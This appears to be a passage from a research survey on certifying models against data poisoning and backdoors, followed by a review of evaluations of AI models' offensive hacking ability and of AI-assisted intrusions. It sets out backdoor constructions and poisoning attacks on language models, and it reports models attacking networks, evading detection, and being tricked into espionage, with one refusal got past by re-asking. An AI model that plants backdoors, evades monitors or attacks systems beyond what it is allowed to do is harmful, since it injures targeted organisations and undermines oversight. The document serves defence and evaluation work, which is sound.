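The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the program assigned examples to shards in turn, one extra example would move all the later ones to different shards and could change every model. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in another shard.

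The method works even if the data already contains poison. A certificate for k = 4 means that making up to four changes to the developer's training set would not change the model's answer. If the attacker added at most four examples, removing them is within that limit, so a model trained on the clean data would give the same answer.

The certificates also cover backdoors, but only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). An input with a trigger gets its own vote and certificate. If the certificate holds, clean models would have given the same answer to that input. A trigger, such as a sticker, that also fools clean models is an ordinary adversarial example, and the vote offers no guarantee against it.

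### What splitting the data costs

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of models. More shards therefore allow larger certificates, but they leave each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on three image datasets. The last column gives the largest number of changes at which certified accuracy was still 50%.

| Training images | Shards | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
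|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| German road signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. On CIFAR-10, where an ordinary model gets about 95% right, voting lowers accuracy by 25 points in exchange for withstanding nine changes to the 50,000 training images. Using more than 50 shards made the certificates smaller, because weak models disagree and the winning label's lead shrinks.

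The results improve greatly if the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels, as when contractors label a company's own photographs. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images, and the program splits only the labels among the models. With 1,000 shards, this version was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 changed labels. A later method, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), tightens the general certificate by using each example in several models.

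### Guarantees for generated text

The proof fails when a language model generates text, because each token affects the next. A certificate for the tenth token counts the models' votes given nine particular preceding tokens. If poison changes the first token, the models continue from a different text and the count no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fix this problem for two kinds of guarantee, which they call stability and validity.

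Stability means that poison cannot change any token. The models vote on one token at a time, and the winning token is added to every model's input before the next vote. If the first token is safe against k changes, the second vote starts from the same text as without the poison. If the second token is safe too, so does the third vote, and so on. The certificate for a passage is therefore the smallest certificate of any token in it.

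This is stricter than many uses require, since it makes no difference whether safe cleaning advice begins with "You" or "To". Validity means only that poison cannot produce a particular harmful output. Targeted Partition Aggregation, Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, calculates how many votes an attacker would have to move for that output to win.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. Ten choose "Sorry", eight choose "I" and two choose "Sure". Changing one vote could tie the first two, so the vote has no stability certificate. An attacker's best way to make "Sure" win is to keep switching votes to it from whichever rival is ahead. Four changes bring the count to 7, 7 and 6, with "Sure" still behind. The vote therefore certifies that four changes cannot produce "Sure", even though a single change might replace one refusal with another.

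### Tool calls

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an agent that has to pick the right tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and used each shard to fine-tune a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model. They counted every valid tool call other than the agent's choice as a harmful output. The median certified radius was 249 out of a possible 250, so for a typical request an attacker would have to corrupt about 0.5% of the data.

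The vote gave the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because a single graphics card had to run 500 models one after another. Running them in parallel would restore the original speed but require much more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers, so that the models could share the computation in the earlier layers. This was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

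Here too, a certified answer can still be wrong. The vote picked the wrong tool for a third of requests, and if 499 of the 500 models make the same mistake, that mistake gets nearly the largest certificate possible.

The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models began as copies of one public model, which probably helps explain why they agreed so often after seeing only 100 examples each. A backdoor in that public model would be in every copy and could make all 500 vote for the attacker's chosen answer.

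### Preference training

In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker certified preference training, using 20 shards and three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three models. The run-off adds a second vote between the two leading tokens.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, simple vote | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
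| First token cannot change, with run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Average length that cannot change, with run-off | 8 tokens | 3–5 tokens | About 1 token |
| First token cannot become the chosen harmful one | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average length before harmful text becomes possible | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

Even one change leaves only about eight tokens guaranteed, less than a sentence. The validity results are more useful, but they rule out only the specific harmful answers the testers supplied, so a differently worded answer could still do the same harm.

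Ghitu and Wicker obtained larger guarantees by assuming that the attacker must use one budget across many prompts. Under this assumption, the harmful first token stayed out of 93–99% of replies against nine changes. This figure describes a group of prompts and does not identify the safe ones, so the lower figures in the table apply to any particular prompt.

Voting also helped against an actual attack much larger than the certificates allow for. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" would make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The highest attack success rate was 48.9% for a single model and 5.7% for the vote. However, the attack had not been adapted to the vote, and each of the 20 voting models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model. The shorter training alone may have weakened the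 backdoor.

### The 501-model problem

Withstanding the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would require a lead of 501 votes (2 × 250 + 1), and so at least 501 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train their 13-billion-parameter model among 501 models would give each about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size.

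Even then, all 501 models would have to output the same token at every step. If the winning token typically gets 80% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the developer needs 716 models, each trained on about 363 million tokens. Training them need not take more computation than usual, because together they process the corpus only once. But hundreds of poorly trained models don't perform as well together as one well-trained model, and all of them must vote on every token they generate.

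Certification is harder for more harmful behaviour. Certifying against the roughly 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' attack on agents would take a million models, each trained on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

A developer could extend the guarantee to cover more poisoned pages by assigning each website to a single shard. An attacker who posts 250 pages on one site would then control only one vote. This wouldn't help against comments scattered over thousands of sites, the attack Graf and colleagues considered feasible.

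A better voting scheme may not help much either. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, a training set of N examples can withstand at most on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn as efficiently as possible. No method could then protect a skill that takes a large part of the corpus to learn against more than a few poisoned documents. The conjecture has not been proved in general.

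### Bounding the effect of poison on training

Another kind of certificate works without splitting the training data. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate how far poison could have moved each of a model's parameters. Their program tracks each parameter through training as a range, which begins as a single number. For each batch, it calculates the lowest and highest gradient that each example could produce. It then widens the range to allow for an attacker who controls the n examples that can move the parameter furthest.

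After training, the program applies the bound propagation described earlier, using ranges for the parameters as well as for the values inside the network. If the same label scores highest for every combination of parameters within those ranges, no permitted poison could have changed the prediction.

Suppose a batch holds 10,000 examples, of which the attacker controls 100, and the program limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1. Replacing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2, so replacing 100 changes the average by at most 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.02, the attacker can move the parameter by at most 0.0004 in that step. After 1,000 steps, the range of possible values would extend 0.4 in each direction. In practice it grows faster, because uncertain parameters make the gradients of clean examples uncertain too. With 100 poisoned examples in a batch of 1,000,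 each step would widen the range ten times as much.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstract Gradient Training* that the calculation typically less than doubles the training time. The ranges it produces are wider than any real attack could make them, because it uses the worst case for every parameter at once, and the examples that do most harm to one parameter are rarely the worst for all the others. Useful guarantees therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than developers would normally choose. The guarantees also weaken as networks grow.

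In the 2024 tests, the method never beat Deep Partition Aggregation on handwritten digits with changed labels, although that defence needed 3,000 models. The method did better when most of a network stayed fixed. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of a small network to recognise an extra disease in retinal scans, using batches that contained 3,000 images of that disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 of those images had wrong labels.

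The slack can be removed completely, but only for tiny models. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the poisoning, the training and the test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee. The paper does this for small linear models, with the random seed and the order of the data fixed in advance.

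*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends randomised smoothing to the training set. The method trains on random samples of the data with noise added, and also adds noise to the input at test time. A single certificate can then cover attacks that stay within set limits on the number of examples changed, the size of each change, and the size of the trigger.

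They also review certificates based on differential privacy, a way of training that caps each example's influence and adds random noise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy setting unrelated to the perturbation budget. For k changes, the limit is e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, ten changes could make a harmful answer at most 2.7 times as likely. For 250 changes, the limit is a factor of 72 billion, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

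### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A dishonest trainer can do more than someone who can only poison data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and sell applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as a different last digit in the loan amount.

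One of their constructions can be added to any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the model, which changes its answer when the small details of an application contain a valid signature. A bank that can only send inputs has no practical way to find one that triggers the backdoor, because it would have to forge a signature. But if the bank can read the model's parameters, it may notice the check.

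The second construction stays hidden even from a bank that has all the parameters and the training data. The company uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. The altered numbers still look random but contain a pattern the company knows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell such a network from one trained honestly, unless someone finds a fast solution to a mathematical problem closely related to those behind modern encryption.

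The proof also limits the robustness certificates described earlier. In the backdoored network, every input has an adversarial example close by, so no input can be validly certified as robust at that distance. An efficient program that could issue certificates for the honestly trained network would therefore distinguish it from the backdoored one, which the proof rules out. This argument does not apply to randomised smoothing, because it certifies the vote rather than the network itself.

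The proof applies to a narrow class of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and that Goldwasser and colleagues did not test it on a real architecture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that one version gives the key holder no real advantage, since someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples.

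Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor works in deep networks, and even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester detect it. It lets the trainer make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. The network must begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input, and its later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences by much. Large language models are not built this way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) uses modern image classifiers, which are closer to the systems used in practice, but its evidence that the backdoors are undetectable comes from tests against selected defences, not from a proof.

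### Poisoned data cannot hide a backdoor this well

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only supply training data cannot plant a backdoor with cryptographic protection, meaning one whose rule for recognising triggers nobody else can work out. The model can learn that rule only from the labels on the poisoned examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

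Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when learning it was as hard as solving a standard cryptographic problem.

The result gives defenders limited reassurance because they need examples of triggered inputs, and reading the model's parameters does not provide them. Examples might come from an investigation after an attack, or from testers who happen to find the trigger. The proof also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned text itself to a secret key, control the random numbers, or edit the parameters.

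### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Buyers who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that further training is unreliable for this, because the signature backdoor can survive it. They suggest that the buyer could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training program. Producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The approach also suits only buyers who know which program they want, and many hire an outside company because they don't.

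In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) propose correcting the model's answers instead. They start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this 101 times with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum about 99% of the time, even if the program is always wrong when given x and y directly.

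The same idea works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear relationship between inputs and outputs. The defender writes the suspicious input as a combination of random points that each look like an ordinary input, then combines the model's answers in the same way. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs will seldom affect any of those points. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because all its noisy copies lie close to the original input, and a malicious trainer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood while barely reducing average accuracy.

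The defender needs no access to the model's parameters and assumes nothing about the model except its average accuracy, which can be measured. Goldwasser and colleagues do, however, assume that the task's correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. They regard their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models. A bank's loan decisions might be close to such a function or rule, but nobody has found one for the correct reply to an open-ended request.

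## How well can AI models attack computer networks?

The strongest AI models of late 2026 broke into a simulated company network with modern protections, without human help and for a few hundred dollars a run. No published test shows whether they could do the same while a security team was watching and responding.

The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. It uses three measures. Individual hacking tasks each test one skill. Time horizons express the results of many such tasks as a length of human working time. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can carry out a whole attack.

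### Separate hacking tasks

In a separate type of task, a model must find and use a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. A program can check the flag, so testers can repeat each task easily and don't need another model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

AISI's tasks have four levels of difficulty and cover skills such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest, expert-level tasks usually require at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks.

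Small differences between models' scores mean little on this measure. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. The two scores reported for Mythos Preview differ by more than that, perhaps because AISI had changed the set of tasks.

A high score also doesn't show that a model can combine its skills. At a contest organised by the training company Hack The Box in April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as 403 human teams, but people did far better on the final challenges, which had several steps (Help Net Security, *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*, 2025). Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such tasks are also simpler than real systems and rarely include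 the monitoring an intruder would have to avoid.

The tasks are also becoming too easy. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on separate challenges in attacking simulated networks and in finding and exploiting software flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 85% respectively. These challenges therefore can't measure any further improvement in later models.

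### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. Testers estimate the human time for each task, run the model on all of them, and find the length at which its success rate falls to the chosen level.

Suppose a model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert t minutes is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + t/60).

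The model completes half of the tasks that take an expert an hour and 80% of those that take 15 minutes, so its 50% horizon is 60 minutes and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Two reports about the same model can therefore give very different horizons if they use different success rates.

AISI mostly uses a success rate of 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test set. The model itself may take more or less time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the test tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

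In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Results from METR, a non-profit research group that measures horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

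Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could no longer measure their horizons properly. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit on computation. To locate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the success rate to drop below 80%, and without them they cannot distinguish a horizon of 15 hours from one of 150.

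Six tasks are also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of tasks of that length, a model that solved all six could still fail on up to 39% of such tasks, at 95% confidence.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which has let it keep using the measure a little longer. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps results comparable over time, but it understates what newer models can do. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's view in late 2026 that the strongest models since February were improving even faster, but there is no new doubling time to compare with the 4.7 months.

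### From single tasks to whole attacks

A cyber range tests planning and persistence as well as technical skill, because each part of the attack depends on the parts before it. AISI has published results from three ranges.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
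| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts in April, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

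In a long attack, small differences in how reliably a model completes each step produce large differences in how often it finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish three runs in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to stall at particular ones. With only ten runs, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck.

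The Cooling Tower range, which simulates an industrial control system, provides firmer evidence that the newer version was better, since no model had completed it before. The earlier failure was weak evidence about Mythos Preview's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

A failed run means only that the model failed within its token limit. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on these ranges, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

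Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network. Their designers had planted flaws that together provided a complete attack route. The ranges had no active defenders and little defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. AISI's results also show that the two were close, which is a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but not to think that either model was weak.

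### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy, a simulation of a company doing sensitive commercial research, to find out whether a model could break into a network designed to resist attack. The American security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026.

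The network has three separate groups of accounts and computers, for corporate, management and research work, so that control of one doesn't automatically give control of the others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists its main protections:

- single sign-on, which manages logins to different services centrally;
- a dedicated workstation for administrators' most sensitive work;
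- signatures or encryption on internal traffic;
- endpoint protection, which is software on each computer that looks for malicious activity.

On The Last Ones, a model had to find a path that someone had laid for it. AISI did not plant a route through the Zero Energy network, so nobody could be sure beforehand that one existed. Each model began on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research group. AISI gave it that objective and no further guidance.

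AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 would put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network above about 78%, at 95% confidence.

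| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Since neither model failed on Zero Energy, their results there now differ only in time and cost.

The models also formed hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, and considers it a sign that the models are better at solving unfamiliar problems by themselves.

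The range took five months to build, and AISI had expected it to last. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports a prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve it. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it more than doubles in the five months needed to build such a range. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI now warns new ranges may be out of date before they are finished.

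### How far the result reaches

Most of the differences between Zero Energy and a real attack helped the models, but some probably made their task harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Overstates what someone using the public versions could do |
| Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no people or AI systems responded to an attack | Made the attack easier |
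| Virtualisation-based security in Windows, including Credential Guard, was off | Made the attack easier |
| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | May have left flaws that a fully updated network would not have |
| A router misconfiguration gave the models early access to internal systems | Made the attack easier |
| The objective was narrow: recovering one administrator's stored password data | Leaves out the theft or disruption that a real attacker would want |
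| The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud login services | Unclear, since most organisations rely on cloud services |
| There were no real users and no neglected old systems | Probably made the attack harder than on many real networks |
| No person guided the models, and their budget and supporting software could have been better | Understates what a skilled attacker could do with them |

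AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing systems first, but the misconfiguration let them reach protected internal services from the start. They still had no login, and the internet was off throughout, a sensible precaution now that models in other tests have entered real companies' systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of the models' starting point as one of "assumed compromise". The 23 successes are therefore evidence about what the models can do once they are inside a network, rather than whether they can get in from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

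Credential Guard may also matter because it protects stored login secrets, and the models' objective was to recover one. AISI turned it off because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Measuring its effect would require repeating the test with the feature on.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also need careful interpretation, because AISI says the model might succeed with more time, more computation or a different set-up. The results therefore do not cleanly separate models that can attack a hardened network from those that cannot.

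### Attacks on a defended network

The largest gap in the evidence is that the tests had no security team responding to the attack. A team that notices an intruder can disconnect machines and cancel logins, so an attacker has to finish before being noticed. If a team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack, one that took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would succeed undetected about 1% of the time. An attack would go undetected about 20% of the time at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and 57% of the time at that model's fastest time. Faster models would give defenders less time to respond, even if the models were no better at hiding.

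The models on Zero Energy may also have been noisier than necessary, since nothing happened when they raised suspicion. A model that expected a response might work more quietly, and probably more slowly.

Irregular's evasion challenges give some indication of how well the models might avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra's improvement on Zero Energy therefore apparently did not come from being better at avoiding detection. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is consistent with its success on Zero Energy, because the two evaluators used different targets and Zero Energy ran with some of its protections off.

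AISI said after its April tests that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy meets only part of that goal. Hack The Box's commercial range, which opened in December 2025, has both attacking and defending roles and lets companies test AI agents alongside people. No one seems to have published results from a range with an active response team.

### Do models help human attackers?

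The range results above are for models working alone. Many real attackers would use a model as an assistant, choosing the target themselves and stepping in when it got stuck. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help such an attacker.

No randomised trial appears to have been published that directly tests how much AI models help people attack networks. Such a trial would give people of similar skill the same practice network to attack, give a random half of them access to a model, and compare how far each group got. It would need both novices and experts, because a model might turn a beginner into a competent attacker but only save an expert some time.

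Comparing AI models with people is a poor substitute for measuring how much the models help people. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute, mentions a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals in some kinds of penetration test on live company networks. That result suggests the agent could do some of the professionals' work, but it doesn't show how much more they would achieve with its help.

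ITPro says the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The increase is a strong sign that attackers are using AI more, although organisations may also have become more likely to notice or report its use. A count of attacks also does not show which ones would have failed without AI.

### A range is not the reader's own network

On a cyber range, different attackers face the same network, so the results can be used to compare models. To learn how resilient an organisation is, a tester has to attack that organisation's own systems while its staff respond.

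The Zero Energy range measures only whether the attacker gained control, not how quickly anyone noticed, how far the damage spread or how long recovery took. Two hospitals could therefore suffer very different harm from a model that solved Zero Energy in every run. Suppose one has people watching its network at night and has practised restoring its records from backups, while the other has backups that nobody has ever tried to restore. A successful break-in might disrupt the first hospital for an afternoon and the second for several weeks.

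AISI also had AI agents attack a separate copy of its own research platform that contained no real data. The exercise assumed that the attacker already had a researcher's access to one machine. AISI found that the results applied equally to the live platform, which the Zero Energy results could not show.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also wrote that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security quotes his view that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He based this judgement on the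 security practices the NCSC commonly sees. AISI's test supports it only indirectly, but it seems reasonable, since a model that can get through a carefully designed network should often get through a poorly secured one.

### How long before open-weight models catch up?

The safeguards on the Astra models do not protect against an open-weight model with the same skills. Defenders therefore have from the release of a closed model until the release of its open-weight equivalent to prepare.

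AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It matches each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar performance, then compares their release dates. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. On individual tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks (cyber ranges), it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it used few ranges. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

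| Source | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| NCSC, December 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The research group Epoch AI gave its estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The NCSC's figure comes from AISI's work, so it isn't separate evidence. All the recent estimates of the lag fall between four and seven months, and AISI's results show that the choice of test could account for most of that spread.

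A gap of a few months can still be a large difference in skill. If the length of the tasks that leading models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind could handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. If the leading models start improving faster, the same gap in months becomes a larger gap in skill.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Claude model. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra attempts help only with attacks the model sometimes completes, and on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but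 AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

Haigh expects open-weight models with skills comparable to the Astra models in 2027. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would put its open-weight equivalent between March and June 2027. That date is uncertain because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came before the jump in skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat that jump. The Astra models have since moved further ahead.

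## How do organisations test whether they would withstand an AI-enabled attack?

Organisations check their defences against standard lists, pay specialists to attack them, search their own software for flaws and rehearse recovering from a break-in. Most of these methods date from a time when intruders took weeks to do the kind of work an AI model can now do overnight. Intrusions since 2025 show which defences made a difference, and so what tests need to measure.

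### Espionage and mass break-ins

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved each new stage. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms running legitimate tests, but their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

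Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. It does not say when the operation began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked unnoticed. The bans were effective because the attackers relied on a service Anthropic controlled. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the victims would have had to notice the intrusions themselves, and Anthropic does not mention any that did.

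Amazon found a much less skilled attacker a few months later. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The devices' management pages were open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker didn't need a software flaw. Amazon noticed the campaign from outside the victims' networks, after the attacker left plans and victims' details on an unprotected server.

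Ordinary precautions then stopped many of the follow-up attacks. The attacker's notes show that they failed against updated software and closed ports, then moved on to easier victims. Amazon shared what it knew with partners, but does not say that it ended the campaign. This is good evidence that basic precautions work, although this attacker could not adapt when the AI's plan failed, whereas the models that later solved the Zero Energy range could.

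### Models that left the test

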